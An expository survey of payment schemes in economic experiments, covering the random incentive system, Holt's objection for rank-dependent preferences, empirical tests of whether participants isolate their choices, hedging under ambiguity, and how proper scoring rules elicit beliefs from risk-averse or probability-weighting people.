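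The same problem can arise when the payments are money. Healy imagines an experiment in which people first divide $100 with a stranger and then answer five questions about risk. A participant who has just kept $90 may gamble more freely with the few dollars at stake afterwards. Five gambles played together are also less risky, relative to their total, than one played alone. People can hedge too, as in Healy's example of two players who earn $1 each if their actions match, where one of them can earn another $1 by guessing what the other did. Guessing the same action she played herself pays her $2 or nothing, but she can get $1 for certain by guessing the opposite action, and her guess then no longer reveals her belief.

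Paying for every choice is incentive compatible if people always prefer the bundle of their favourite options from each question to any other bundle. The shoes, the wealth effect and the hedge all violate this condition, so many experimenters instead use the random incentive system, in which the participant answers every question and the experimenter pays for one selected by a die roll. Participants have no reason to assemble a bundle because they receive only one of their choices.

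The idea is at least as old as the Allais paradox. In 1954, Savage described a hot man who would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once the man is entitled to the swim, asking him to choose between a shower and a beer no longer shows which he prefers on its own, because he would be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. Savage proposed having the man rank all three, then drawing two at random and giving him the one he had ranked higher. He credited the device to the statistician W. Allen Wallis and said he had since seen Allais use it.

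In his 2007 note *Message to referees who want to embark on yet another discussion*, the decision theorist Peter Wakker called paying for one randomly drawn choice almost the only incentive system in use for individual choice. That looks overstated. Healy counted experiments in leading economics journals as of 2011, and ten of those on individual choice involved more than one task. Five of the ten paid for every task, and four paid for one drawn at random. Healy adds that the theory was unclear at the time. The random draw replaces the bundle of payments with a lottery, and economists disagreed about how that lottery affects the answers.

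### Holt's objection

*Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2019) uses two questions to illustrate Holt's 1986 argument that the random draw can distort the answers of people who violate independence. The lottery l pays $3 or nothing at even odds.

- Question 1: l, or $1 for sure?
- Question 2: l, or $2 for sure?

A fair coin determines which question counts. The participant has rank-dependent preferences with u(x) = x^0.75 and a weighting function with w(¼) = ⅓, w(½) = ½ and w(¾) = ⅔. The utilities of $0, $1, $2 and $3 are 0, 1, 1.682 and 2.280. On its own, l has utility ½ × 2.280 = 1.140, so the participant prefers $2 to l and l to $1. The truthful answers are l in question 1 and $2 in question 2.

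Suppose the person applies reduction and so looks only at the final chances of each sum. The truthful answers give nothing with probability ¼, $2 with probability ½ and $3 with probability ¼, which is worth

w(¾)·u(2) + w(¼)·[u(3) − u(2)] = ⅔ × 1.682 + ⅓ × 0.598 = 1.320.

If the person falsely takes the $1 in question 1, they get $1 or $2 at even odds, which is worth

u(1) + w(½)·[u(2) − u(1)] = 1 + ½ × 0.682 = 1.341.

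| Answers to questions 1 and 2 | Final chances | Value |
|---|---|---|
| l and $2 (truthful) | ¼ of $0, ½ of $2, ¼ of $3 | 1.320 |
| $1 and $2 | ½ of $1, ½ of $2 | 1.341 |
| l and l | ½ of $0, ½ of $3 | 1.140 |
| $1 and l | ¼ of $0, ½ of $1, ¼ of $3 | 1.093 |

The person does best by misreporting their preference in question 1. An experimenter who treats the answers as truthful will conclude that l is worth less than $1 to the person, when its certainty equivalent is about $1.19.

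The distortion comes from the $2 that the person can win through question 2. If they answer $1 in question 1, then $2 is the best possible outcome, and its probability of ½ gets a decision weight of ½. If they answer l, the possible $3 moves $2 to the middle of the ranking, where the same probability gets a weight of only ⅓. Choosing l over $1 therefore adds 0.260 to question 1's part of the total but takes 0.280 off question 2's part. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities has no such interaction between the questions, and values the truthful answers at 1.411 and the false ones at 1.341.

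The person has only a small incentive to answer falsely, since the false answers are worth about $1.48 to them and the truthful ones about $1.45. But an experimenter who infers preferences from choices needs the truthful answers to be worth the most.

### A weaker condition than expected utility

Karni and Safra's theorem about selling prices assumes reduction of compound lotteries. Healy recalls that many authors overlooked this assumption and came to believe that the random incentive system was incentive compatible only for expected-utility maximisers. In 2018 Azrieli, Chambers and Healy published a condition under which the system is incentive compatible without expected utility.

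Each option is treated as a single, indivisible object, so l is one object and $1 is another, and the person may rank these objects in any consistent way. One lottery over the objects dominates another if, for every object x, it gives at least as high a chance of something the person likes at least as much as x, and a higher chance for some x. The theorem is that the random incentive system is incentive compatible for anyone who never prefers a dominated lottery to the one that dominates it.

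Suppose question 7 counts with probability 1/40. Replacing the truthful answer to question 7 with a false one moves a 1/40 chance from the object the person prefers in that question to one they like less, and changes nothing else. Each further false answer has the same effect for its own question, so the truthful set of answers dominates every other set. The argument doesn't depend on why the person ranks the objects as they do, so it holds even if the ranking shows the Allais pattern.

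In Holt's example, both sets of answers give an even chance of $2. The other half of the probability goes to l if the person answers truthfully and to $1 otherwise. The truthful answers therefore dominate, and the person who prefers the false ones violates the condition.

It may seem odd that someone with rank-dependent preferences can do this, since respect for dominance is one of the theory's selling points. But the theory guarantees dominance in terms of money. Judged by final sums, neither set of answers dominates the other: the truthful ones offer a chance of $3 and the false ones guarantee at least $1. The person goes wrong, from the experimenter's point of view, by opening the sealed object l and mixing its contents with the contents of question 2. (Harrison and Swarthout, whose criticism of the system comes up below, resist calling such answers untruthful. They may be a true report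 of what the person wants from the experiment as a whole.)

Someone with the same utilities and weights who satisfies compound independence treats l as a single prize, as good as $1.19. To them the truthful answers give an even chance of $2 or l, worth 1.140 + ½ × (1.682 − 1.140) = 1.411. The false answers are still worth 1.341, so they tell the truth. The condition that Azrieli and colleagues call monotonicity amounts to compound independence applied to the draw among the questions.

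The 2018 version of the theorem doesn't require participants to accept the stated odds. Whatever number comes up on the die, truthful answers yield something at least as good as false ones would have. A participant who suspects the die is loaded should therefore still answer truthfully, provided they think every question has some chance of counting. Healy lists several theories that satisfy the condition, including regret theory and the original 1979 version of prospect theory, in which people set aside the parts that options have in common. Theories in which people replace each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent also satisfy it.

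In Segal's account of preference reversals, the stated BDM price altered the chance of reaching the bundle of acceptable offers. In the random incentive system, by contrast, the answers don't affect which question counts. Even if a participant groups questions 1 to 20 into one bundle and questions 21 to 40 into another, a better answer to question 7 still improves the first bundle, and therefore the whole lottery.

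The theorem requires the experimenter to fix the questions in advance. Suppose a person prefers a to b and b to c, picks one of the three, and then picks one of the two that remain. If a coin decides which pick counts, choosing a then b and choosing b then a both give an even chance of each, so the person has no reason to name their favourite first. If the second pick is more likely to count, they have a reason not to. Experimenters often save time by choosing later questions based on earlier answers, which can create the same incentive to misreport. Healy proposes basing the payment on a fixed list of questions and using the person's answers to infer what they would have chosen in the questions they weren't asked.

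### Other ways to pay

If nothing is known about how a person's ranking of objects extends to lotteries over them, no scheme is incentive compatible for more than one question. If the experimenter assumes only dominance, the 2018 result rules out almost every scheme except the random draw. Some faces of the die can pay a fixed prize regardless of the answers, and others can pay for a question the experimenter never asked, if the answers settle it. For example, someone who has chosen between x and y, y and z, and x and z has revealed which of the three they like best, so some faces can pay them that object.

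In a later paper, Azrieli and colleagues found a few more schemes for people who accept the stated probabilities. With the same three questions, the experimenter can give the person's best object with probability 0.6 and the second best with probability 0.4. A random draw among the questions can't do this for every possible ranking. The second-best object wins only one of the three pairs, so each pair would need a 0.4 chance of being drawn, and those chances would add up to more than 1. The truthful answers still dominate under the new scheme. But such schemes depend on questions that overlap in this way, and Azrieli and colleagues conclude that the random draw is the only broadly applicable scheme.

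The same authors show that when people apply reduction and the experimenter has to allow for every rank-dependent preference, no payment scheme makes truthful answers strictly best, even for Holt's two questions. A scheme here is any rule that assigns to each pair of answers one of the three objects, or a random draw among them. A proof by contradiction takes four steps.

1. Take someone who likes $2 best and is exactly indifferent between l and $1. The slightest change in their preferences can switch the truthful answers from "l and $2" to "$1 and $2". The payments for these two pairs of answers must therefore be equally good for this person, or someone with almost the same preferences would gain by lying.
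2. The indifference between l and $1 depends only on w(½) and the utilities of the sums $0, $1 and $3. If the two payments differ and either involves a random draw, changing w at other probabilities, or changing the utility of $2, can make one payment better without disturbing the indifference. So neither payment can involve a draw. That leaves only one possibility: "l and $2" pays l for certain, and "$1 and $2" pays $1 for certain.
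3. Now take someone who likes $1 least and is indifferent between l and $2. By the same reasoning, "l and l" must pay l for certain, and "l and $2" must pay $2 for certain.
4. The answers "l and $2" would then have to pay l for certain and also $2 for certain.

An experimenter can pay for every choice if preferences are restricted to those in Yaari's theory and a single die roll settles all the lotteries, with high rolls giving the better prizes in each. Utility in Yaari's theory is linear in money, so there are no wealth effects, and this arrangement keeps the gambles from offsetting one another. The value of the total is therefore the sum of the values of the separate answers. Harrison and Swarthout (2012), in *The Independence Axiom and the Bipolar Behaviorist*, reported that other economists had devised payment schemes for Yaari's theory, but knew of none for rank-dependent utility in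 general.

### The charge of inconsistency

This gap matters because economists have estimated rank-dependent utility largely from experiments that pay for one random choice. In *Experimental payment protocols and the Bipolar Behaviorist* (2014), Harrison and Swarthout accuse researchers of holding two opposite views of the same axiom. When researchers analyse each choice, they conclude that people weight probabilities and so violate independence. When they pay for one choice out of thirty, they assume that independence holds, since otherwise the other twenty-nine questions might have influenced the answer. The better the evidence for probability weighting, the more doubt it casts on the payments that produced it. (Harrison and Swarthout admit to the same inconsistency at times in their own work.)

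Researchers often defend this payment method by saying that people treat each question in isolation. Harrison and Swarthout object that this "isolation effect", when stated formally, is the very axiom in dispute. They are also unconvinced by the argument that nobody could optimise over a whole experiment. They quote an exchange in which an author told a referee that thirty two-way choices allow 2³⁰ sets of answers, more than a billion, so participants were unlikely to look for the best one. The referee replied that people might behave as if they had, and the editor agreed.

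A better reply is that the random incentive system needs only compound independence when the options are one-stage lotteries. A researcher can therefore consistently hold that participants violate independence because they fail to reduce compound lotteries, and that they answer every question truthfully. Harrison and Swarthout distinguish the two assumptions carefully and grant in a footnote that one need not take a "bipolar" stance.

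They are less impressed with the resulting theory, a recursive version of rank-dependent utility that values the experiment stage by stage. They note that nobody has estimated it, whereas empirical work uses the standard version. This objection seems weaker than the original charge. If participants satisfy compound independence, the standard formula correctly describes their choices between one-stage lotteries, and the researcher does not have to model the thirty questions together.

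But a researcher who defends the random incentive system this way must accept a strong claim, that participants can value the same final chance of a prize differently when it comes in two steps rather than one. A person with linear utility and Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting function w would value a 25 per cent chance of $100, offered as a single draw, at 100 × w(0.25), or about $29. If the prize instead depends on two coin tosses both landing heads, a first head leaves the person with an even chance of $100, which they value at about $42. Compound independence lets us replace that chance with its certainty equivalent, so the whole gamble is worth w(0.5) × 42, or about $18. The person would therefore pay about $11 more for the single draw.

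A researcher who justifies random payment by assuming that subjects don't reduce compound lotteries must keep that assumption in the rest of the study. If some questions contain two-stage gambles, the researcher cannot multiply the probabilities together and apply the one-stage formula. This rules out a common shortcut for analysing selling prices, because a BDM question is itself a compound lottery. Applying the estimated weights to investments or insurance claims that depend on several successive events also requires specifying where one stage ends and the next begins.

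An experimenter can avoid all this by asking each person a single question and paying them for their answer, but then no one makes both Allais choices. The experimenter instead has to compare the proportion who take A over B in one group with the proportion who take C over D in another. This requires groups large enough for individual differences to average out, or an assumption that the groups have similar preferences. Violations can also cancel out. If as many people would choose A and D as would choose B and C, the two proportions match even though many people violate independence. Harrison and Swarthout recommend single questions for confirming any important anomaly, but say they still use random payment in their own research for lack of a better alternative. They ask researchers to at least state openly that they relax independence for the choices but assume it for the payment.

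Unknown probabilities raise a similar problem. Suppose a bag holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. One question offers a choice between $10 if a ball drawn from the bag is red and a known 45 per cent chance of $10. A second question is the same, except that the bet is on black. Someone with ambiguity aversion, who prefers known chances to unknown ones, may take the 45 per cent in either question alone. But if a coin flip selects which question counts, betting on red in one and black in the other gives them a 50 per cent overall chance of winning, whatever the bag contains. Anyone who combines the questions this way will look as if they don't mind unknown odds. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) reports an experiment that found signs that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants combined their choices, while the other half treated each one separately.

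## Do people in fact treat each choice separately?

Random payment gives participants a reason to answer truthfully if they treat each question as though it were the only one, which experimenters call isolation. In the usual test of isolation, one group makes a single choice between a safer and a riskier option and gets whatever they chose. A second group makes the same choice along with several others, and a random draw determines which one is paid out. If people isolate their choices, about the same proportion of each group should take the safer option.

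Healy points out that the groups in this comparison differ in which questions they see as well as in how the experimenter pays them. An option can look better or worse beside others. A €30 bottle of wine, for example, seems cheaper on a list that also has one at €90. So the groups may choose differently even if random payment has no effect of its own. Healy proposes giving both groups all the questions and telling the first group in advance which one counts.

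### Early tests with small groups

*Does the Random-Lottery Incentive System Elicit True Preferences?* (Starmer and Sugden, 1991) used a design close to this. Participants answered 22 questions, the first 20 of them hypothetical. The last two tested for the Allais paradox and appeared on the same page. Some participants knew which of the two would count, while for others a random draw decided later. Each group had 40 people. By Healy's calculation, the difference between payment methods was not significant in one comparison (p = 0.36) but was significant in the other (p = 0.04).

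The same economists and Robin Cubitt published three more experiments in 1998. In one, 202 people each made 20 decisions. The first decision counted for one group, the second counted for another, and a random draw determined which decision counted for the other two groups. How people were paid made no significant difference to their answers to either decision (p = 0.69 and p = 0.12).

*Validated RIS* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2025) describes a 1989 experiment in which the economist Colin Camerer told 80 people which of their choices counted and let them revise it. Only two did. But when Camerer simply repeated a question, people gave the same answer only 68 per cent of the time. Showing people their earlier choice probably encourages them to stick to it, so the small number of revisions is weak evidence that their first answers were honest.

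The early tests could also have missed quite large effects. With 40 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, a conventional test has a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of about 30 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so finding no significant difference in groups of this size is weak evidence of isolation.

### When a second question changes the answer

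In *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice Problems, the Isolation Hypothesis and Random Incentive Mechanisms*, Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt found effects of about that size by adding a single question. In two experiments with 581 people at the University of Kiel, everyone chose between a coin toss for €10 and a sure sum, which was €4 in the first experiment and €5 in the second. Some faced only this question. Others also faced a second one, and a coin toss determined which of the two counted.

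| Second question | Took the toss for €10 over €4 | Took the toss for €10 over €5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 31% |
| €1 less for sure, or a toss for €12 | 52%, 59% | 29%, 34% |
| €1 more for sure, or a toss for €8 | 81%, 79% | 53%, 43% |

(Where there are two figures, the first is for people who answered the extra question first.)

The extra question seems to work by contrast. A toss for €10 looks poor beside a toss for €12, and €4 looks good beside €3. The opposite contrast made the toss for €10 more popular in the second experiment, but in the first the toss was already so popular that its share could hardly rise. Four of the eight comparisons with the single-question groups showed a significant difference, one of them only at the 10 per cent level.

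Holt's argument about reducing the experiment to one lottery fits these results less well. Someone with linear utility and Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights values the toss for €10 at €4.21 on its own, so they prefer it to €4. When the experiment also includes a choice between €5 and a toss for €8, they take the €5. If they reduce the whole experiment to one lottery, it is worth €4.42 to them if they also take the €4, because they are then certain of at least €4, but only €4.30 if they take the toss for €10. They would therefore switch to the €4, yet the proportion of participants who took the toss barely changed. When the extra question instead includes a toss for €12, the same person would keep the toss for €10, yet the proportion of participants who took it fell by 24 to 31 percentage points. Other weights and utilities would give other predictions, but contrast is the simpler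 explanation, and it might have had the same effect under any payment scheme.

In *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, the same three economists, Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt, also compared payment schemes directly. They gave 231 people one choice each from a set of five. Seven other groups of about 40 people made all five choices, each group under a different scheme. The last column of the table covers one of the five choices, between $6 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $10.

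| What the participant receives | Safer choices, all pairs | Safer choices, $6 or 80% chance of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| The only choice they make | 29% | 16% |
| One random choice, with no preview of the questions | 45% | 45% |
| One random choice, after a preview | 39% | 50% |
| One random result, with each lottery played out at once | 25% | 43% |
| Every result, immediately | 22% | 23% |
| Every result at the end, from separate draws | 43% | 53% |
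| Every result at the end, from one shared draw | 35% | 53% |
| One fifth of every result, from one shared draw | 35% | 35% |

If people isolated their choices, the figures in each column would be roughly equal. Instead, people looked more risk averse under standard random payment than when they made a single choice. This was true even of the first choice in the group without a preview. After adjusting for differences between the lotteries and the participants, Cox and colleagues estimate that these people were 27 percentage points more likely to take the safer option in their first choice than people who made only one. Contrast with other options cannot explain this, since neither group had seen any. The only difference was that one group knew more choices would follow and that a random draw would select one for payment. Cox and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the later questions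 made people more cautious.

But seeing the other questions does affect people's choices. Cox and colleagues gave 77 more people all five pairs, with the first four choices hypothetical and the fifth certain to count. On the three pairs used for the real choice, 35 per cent took the safer option, compared with 23 per cent of people who saw only one pair. Under random payment with a preview, the average for these three pairs was 38 per cent. Most of the gap between 23 and 38 per cent therefore appeared without random payment.

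The payment scheme can also change estimates of probability weighting. Harrison and Swarthout fitted both expected utility and rank-dependent utility to choices from 75 people who each made a single choice, and to choices from people who each made thirty, one of which counted. The estimates for expected utility were about the same under both schemes, but those for rank-dependent utility differed significantly. This gives some support to their claim that researchers estimate probability weighting with a method that may distort it. But the comparison has the flaw Healy describes, because one group had seen thirty questions and the other had seen one.

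### One list or separate screens

Brown and Healy (2018), in *Separated decisions*, removed this flaw. Participants made 20 choices, one per row, between a safe option and a risky one that improved from row to row. For some, a random draw decided which row determined their payment. Others knew that only row 14 did, but still had to answer the rest. Each group had 60 to 63 people. The two payment methods produced significantly different answers in row 14 when all the rows appeared in one list, but not when they appeared on separate screens in random order.

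Healy's explanation is that a list encourages people to make one decision, about where to switch from safe to risky, instead of 20. Separate screens break this up. (The new version changed both the layout and the order, and he and Brown did not test which of the two mattered.)

The list experiment also shows how the usual comparison, between a randomly paid list and a single question, can hide the effect of random payment. Random payment made people switch later in the list, while seeing the whole list made them switch earlier, although the second effect fell just short of significance. Because the two effects nearly cancelled out, an experimenter who made only the usual comparison would have found little difference and concluded that random payment was harmless.

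Some of the conflict between studies comes from their designs. A contrast effect can be mistaken for a failure to treat choices separately, or it can offset a real failure and hide it. Results may also depend on whether the questions appear on the same page.

### Do people reduce compound lotteries?

People can fail to isolate their choices without reducing the whole experiment to one lottery. The Allais choices can test for reduction. Suppose a coin decides whether someone's choice between A and B counts or their choice between C and D. Choosing A and D then gives a 45 per cent chance of nothing, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 5 per cent chance of $5 million. Choosing B and C gives the same chances, so a person who reduces the experiment has no reason to prefer the usual Allais pattern, A and D, to its opposite, B and C. If either pattern is clearly more common than the other under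 random payment, at least some people are not reducing.

Starmer and Sugden rejected full reduction in their data. Cox and colleagues reply that this does not establish isolation, because people may be influenced by some of their other choices without combining all of them. They consider full reduction implausible anyway in experiments with many questions, where people often see each question only when they have to answer it.

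A more direct test is to offer people the same final chances in one stage and in two. Glenn Harrison, Jimmy Martínez-Correa and Todd Swarthout did this in a 2015 study. They found violations of reduction of compound lotteries when people made many choices and one was randomly selected for payment, but none when each person made a single choice. The usual defence of random payment relies on people not reducing compound lotteries, but on this evidence, random payment itself might cause the violations.

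Calford and Chakraborty ran a larger online test with 1,003 people. Each person made 24 choices, then a 25th that repeated an earlier question. Before the last choice, they learned whether it alone would determine their payment or whether a random one of the first 24 would. This let Calford and Chakraborty compare the same person's answers to the same question under both kinds of payment. They did this for four questions. The table shows how often people chose the safer option in the three lottery questions and the right answer in the fourth.

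| Question | One random choice counts | This choice counts for certain |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for sure, or an 80% chance of $7 | 82% | 84% |
| The same options, but with a 75% chance of getting nothing first | 74% | 69% |
| A 25% chance of $5, or a 20% chance of $7 | 54% | 75% |
| Which picture has more black dots? | 61% | 84% |

The second and third questions have the same final probabilities, though the second reaches them in two stages and the third in one. Payment had a significant effect only on answers to the third and fourth questions.

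The dots question is especially informative because everyone prefers the $6 for a right answer to the $1 for a wrong one, so participants just have to count the dots. They spent a median of 20 seconds on it under random payment and 57 seconds when it was certain to determine their payment. Each of the first 24 choices had a 1 in 48 chance of determining the payment, so the extra $5 for a right answer was worth about 10 cents on average. Participants who knew that their last answer would not affect their payment did no better than guessing.

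This suggests a reason for distorted answers that has little to do with the axioms. The incentive theorems assume that people know which option they prefer, and compound independence then gives them a reason to say so. But if it takes effort to work out which option is better, a small chance of payment may not be worth the effort. Answers to the third lottery question fit this account. When the answer did not count towards payment, 45 per cent took the safer option, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. For the first two questions, unpaid answers were about the same as paid ones, and random payment did not detectably distort them.

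The size of the distortion is uncertain. Calford and Chakraborty also recruited 490 people who answered only one question each, and 64 per cent of those who got the third question took the safer option. This share is closer to the result under random payment, but its difference from 75 per cent was not quite significant.

These errors matter for research on expected utility because the first and third questions together test for the common-ratio effect. Under random payment, 41 per cent of people violated the independence axiom by taking the safer option in one question and the riskier in the other. When Calford and Chakraborty replaced the answers to the third question with ones that were certain to count, the share fell to 31 per cent, which suggests that some of the apparent violations were careless answers.

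The data support compound independence more than reduction. Compound independence requires the same choice in the first and second questions, and 77 per cent of people complied. The same percentage gave the same answer when the second question was repeated, so compliance could hardly have been higher. Reduction requires the same choice in the second and third questions, and 63 per cent complied after the correction, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The remaining disagreements went in both directions about equally often, so many of them could be noise too. People who satisfied compound independence in a separate set of questions were 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to answer consistently under the two kinds of payment, as the theory predicts.

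### Hedging an unknown probability

The temptation to combine questions is greater when the probabilities are unknown, because two bets can cancel each other's uncertainty. Baillon and colleagues used two bags, each holding two chips. The known bag held one red and one blue chip, and participants did not know the colours in the unknown bag. One question offered a choice between €10 if a red chip came out of the known bag and €10.20 if a red chip came out of the unknown bag. The other question offered the same bets on blue.

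Someone who dislikes unknown odds may well give up the extra 20 cents when asked either question alone. But together the two questions allow the same hedge as the earlier bets on red and black balls. When a die decides which question counts, choosing the unknown bag twice gives an even chance of €10.20 whatever the bag contains, while choosing the known bag twice gives the same chance of only €10.

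In a control group of 84 people, each person picked a colour and made one choice. Half took the known bag, showing they were willing to pay to avoid ambiguity. Four other groups of about 87 people answered either two or six questions, and a die selected one. Only 25 to 29 per cent of them took the known bag for both colours. Comparing these rates gives the estimate that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants combined their choices.

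People who answered at random would also produce rates of 50 and 25 per cent. But they would choose all four combinations of bags about equally often, and the participants didn't. In one group of 87, 35 people took the unknown bag twice, while only 6 took it for red and the known bag for blue.

Healy agrees that random payment is not incentive compatible here, but doubts that hedging is the whole explanation. About a third of people who answered two questions chose a different bag in each. If someone takes the known bag for red and the unknown bag for blue, their chance of winning is 75 per cent if the unknown chip is blue and 25 per cent if it is red, so they still face uncertainty. They may think one colour is more likely, or just like to mix their choices.

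There is also some tension with an earlier finding by Yoram Halevy, one of Baillon's co-authors. He reported in 2007 that people who reduce ordinary compound lotteries tend to be indifferent to ambiguity, which suggests that ambiguity-averse people would be bad at combining their choices. But hedging with the two bags doesn't require full reduction. It works as long as the person doesn't care whether the die or the chip comes first.

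### What the remedies cost

One possible remedy is to select the question that determines payment before anyone answers. In the Prince method, proposed by Cathleen Johnson and co-authors, each participant first draws a sealed envelope containing that question. Their answers can't change what is in the envelope, so they may find it easier to treat each question as if it were the one inside.

Baillon and colleagues tried this in two of their groups and expected it to help. With two questions, 29 per cent took the known bag for both colours when the envelopes came first, which was not significantly different from the 25 per cent when the die came last. In a follow-up with 215 people, they drew the envelopes before filling the unknown bag, so that some theories would no longer predict a benefit from hedging. Ambiguity aversion was still 11 percentage points less common than among people with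 a single choice, although the evidence was weaker (p = 0.09), partly because the pandemic cut the experiment short. Envelopes might work better for ordinary lotteries, but a participant with 40 questions would still know that any one question is unlikely to be in the envelope.

Separate screens take almost no extra effort, but they make people look less consistent. Some of Brown and Healy's participants took the risky option in one row and refused a better risky option in another. Other experimenters have given up scrambled lists for this reason. Brown and Healy argue that the inconsistencies are real and that an ordered list hides them. Separation is not a complete solution, however. Calford and Chakraborty showed their four questions one at a time in random order, and random payment still distorted the answers to two of them.

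The alternative schemes that Cox and colleagues tested also depend on assumptions. Paying for everything with one shared draw is justified if people follow Yaari's theory, but not if utility is curved. Paying for each choice immediately requires that earlier winnings don't affect later choices, and Cox and colleagues found no significant sign that they did. After adjusting for differences between the lotteries and the participants, this scheme and the one that plays out each lottery immediately came closest to the single-choice group in the overall share of safer choices. But when lotteries were played out immediately, people chose the safe $6 far more often than in the single-choice group (43 per cent against 16) and the safer option in another pair far less often (10 per cent against 29). These differences offset each other in the overall share, but they matter to an experimenter who wants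 to know how people choose between particular lotteries.

Giving each person one question avoids all these problems but requires many more participants. Cox and colleagues needed 231 people to get 231 answers this way, while 40 people under random payment supplied 200. In Calford and Chakraborty's compromise, each participant answers many questions and then repeats one, and for some participants the repeated answer is certain to count. Researchers can use the repeated answers to detect which questions random payment has distorted, and sometimes to correct the distortion. But for half of the participants the repeated answer did not count, so even with 1,003 people there were only 122 to 140 fully paid answers to each question.

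Asking only one question also limits what the experimenter can learn about attitudes to ambiguity. People who choose their own winning colour and still take the known bag must dislike ambiguity. Those who take the unknown bag may like ambiguity, or may believe their colour is more likely. To tell these apart, the experimenter must either assume that people consider both colours equally likely or ask about both, which brings back the opportunity to hedge.

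## What does a scoring rule elicit from someone who weights probabilities?

An investigator who watches a person choose between a bet and a known chance learns only one bound on that person's belief. Under a scoring rule, the person states the probability itself and is paid by a formula, so a single answer selects one bet from a continuous range. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known formula in 1950, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti later reached the idea independently.

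### Why honesty pays under the quadratic rule

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r that it will rain tomorrow. Under the quadratic scoring rule, she receives 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − r² if it stays dry, in some unit of money. Raising r increases the first payment and reduces the second. If she believes that the chance of rain is p, her average payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p + 2pr − r².

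The derivative with respect to r is 2(p − r), which is zero when r = p. A risk-neutral expected-utility maximiser therefore does best by reporting her true belief, so the rule is proper. Any other report lowers her expected payoff by (r − p)². If she shades her report by 10 percentage points, she loses only a hundredth of a unit on average, so even a slight dislike of the bet that an honest report gives her can outweigh the gain from reporting honestly.

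Savage showed in 1971 how to construct every proper scoring rule, and Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, build on his result. Each report fixes two payments, so the average payment from that report is a straight line when plotted against the belief p. Honesty is best at every belief if, at p = r, no line is higher than the one for report r. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always a convex curve. A rule is therefore proper exactly when some convex function H gives the payments

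H(r) + h(r)(1 − r) if the event happens, and H(r) − h(r)r if it does not,

where h(r) is the slope of H at r. (At a kink, any slope between those on the two sides will do.) The quadratic rule comes from H(r) = 1 − r + r². Another common choice, H(r) = r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), gives the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what actually happened.

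### Risk aversion pulls reports towards one half

Liu and Saona give an example with payments 100 times as large. An analyst who believes that a project has a 0.75 chance of success and reports 0.75 receives 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain 75 to reporting 0.75, but does better still with a report between 0.5 and 0.75. For someone whose utility is the square root of money, the best report is about 0.69.

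A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who thinks success is more likely than failure always does better by reporting a probability of success slightly above one half than by reporting exactly one half. When the report r is near 0.5, the payments for success and failure are almost equal, and utility is nearly linear over such a small range, so raising r slightly above 0.5 is a favourable bet.

An investigator who knows the person's utility function can also correct for it easily. In 1969 Robert Winkler proposed applying the inverse of that function to the usual score to set the payment. With square-root utility, the investigator pays the square of the score. The person's utility then equals the score, so honesty is best again. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, calls this a tailored rule.

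### The report of a rank-dependent person

Suppose someone has linear utility, weights probabilities by rank, and treats a believed chance like a stated one. If the better of two outcomes has probability p, it gets weight w(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w(p). The report r determines which outcome is better, since rain brings the larger payment if r is above one half and dry weather does if r is below it.

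- For reports above one half, rain has the weight w(p), and the value of the bet is w(p)[1 − (1 − r)²] + [1 − w(p)](1 − r²). This is the risk-neutral formula with w(p) in place of p, so the best report is w(p), if w(p) is above one half.
- For reports below one half, dry weather has the weight w(1 − p), which leaves 1 − w(1 − p) for rain. The best report is 1 − w(1 − p), if that is below one half.
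- If w(p) and w(1 − p) are both at most one half, moving away from r = 0.5 in either direction makes the bet worse, and the best report is exactly one half.

With Tversky and Kahneman's weights (γ = 0.61), w(p) reaches one half when p is about 0.645. Every belief between roughly 0.355 and 0.645 therefore produces the same report.

| True belief | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 |
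| 0.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |

A person who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 and reports it honestly receives 0.84 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. Since w(0.6) is 0.474, the person values this bet at 0.64 + 0.474 × 0.20 = 0.735, which is less than the 0.75 guaranteed by reporting 0.5. Reporting 0.4 is even worse, with a value of 0.714.

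Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, trace the flat region to a jump in the weights where the two payments cross. For the person who believes 0.6, rain has a weight of 0.47 when it brings the larger payment and 0.63 when it brings the smaller one, so the person is reluctant to bet on or against rain. The edges of the flat region depend only on where w(p) and w(1 − p) reach one half, so smaller stakes or concave utility would not move them.

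The shape of w matters a good deal more. Kothiyal and colleagues also plot reports using Prelec's formula for w, and there the flat region runs only from 0.43 to 0.57. (If w(0.5) is above one half, there is no flat region. The best report instead jumps across one half, and the person never reports it.)

### How often people report one half

In *Lossed in translation*, Offerman and Palley (2015) tested the quadratic rule on events with known probabilities. In each of twenty rounds, students stated the probability that a random whole number from 0 to 100 would fall at or below a given limit, and they were paid for one round chosen at random. The 45 students who faced the ordinary rule could earn between €3 and €15, or a sure €12 by reporting 50 per cent.

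A report of one half was right in about one round out of twenty, but the students gave it 39.8 per cent of the time. When the true probability was about 45 or 55 per cent, they gave it 62.2 per cent of the time. Six students gave it in every round. If everyone had the standard weights, they would report one half in six of the twenty rounds, or 30 per cent, and always when the true probability was near 45 or 55 per cent. Evidently, some students reported truthfully even when the probability was close to one half, while others reported one half even when it was much further away.

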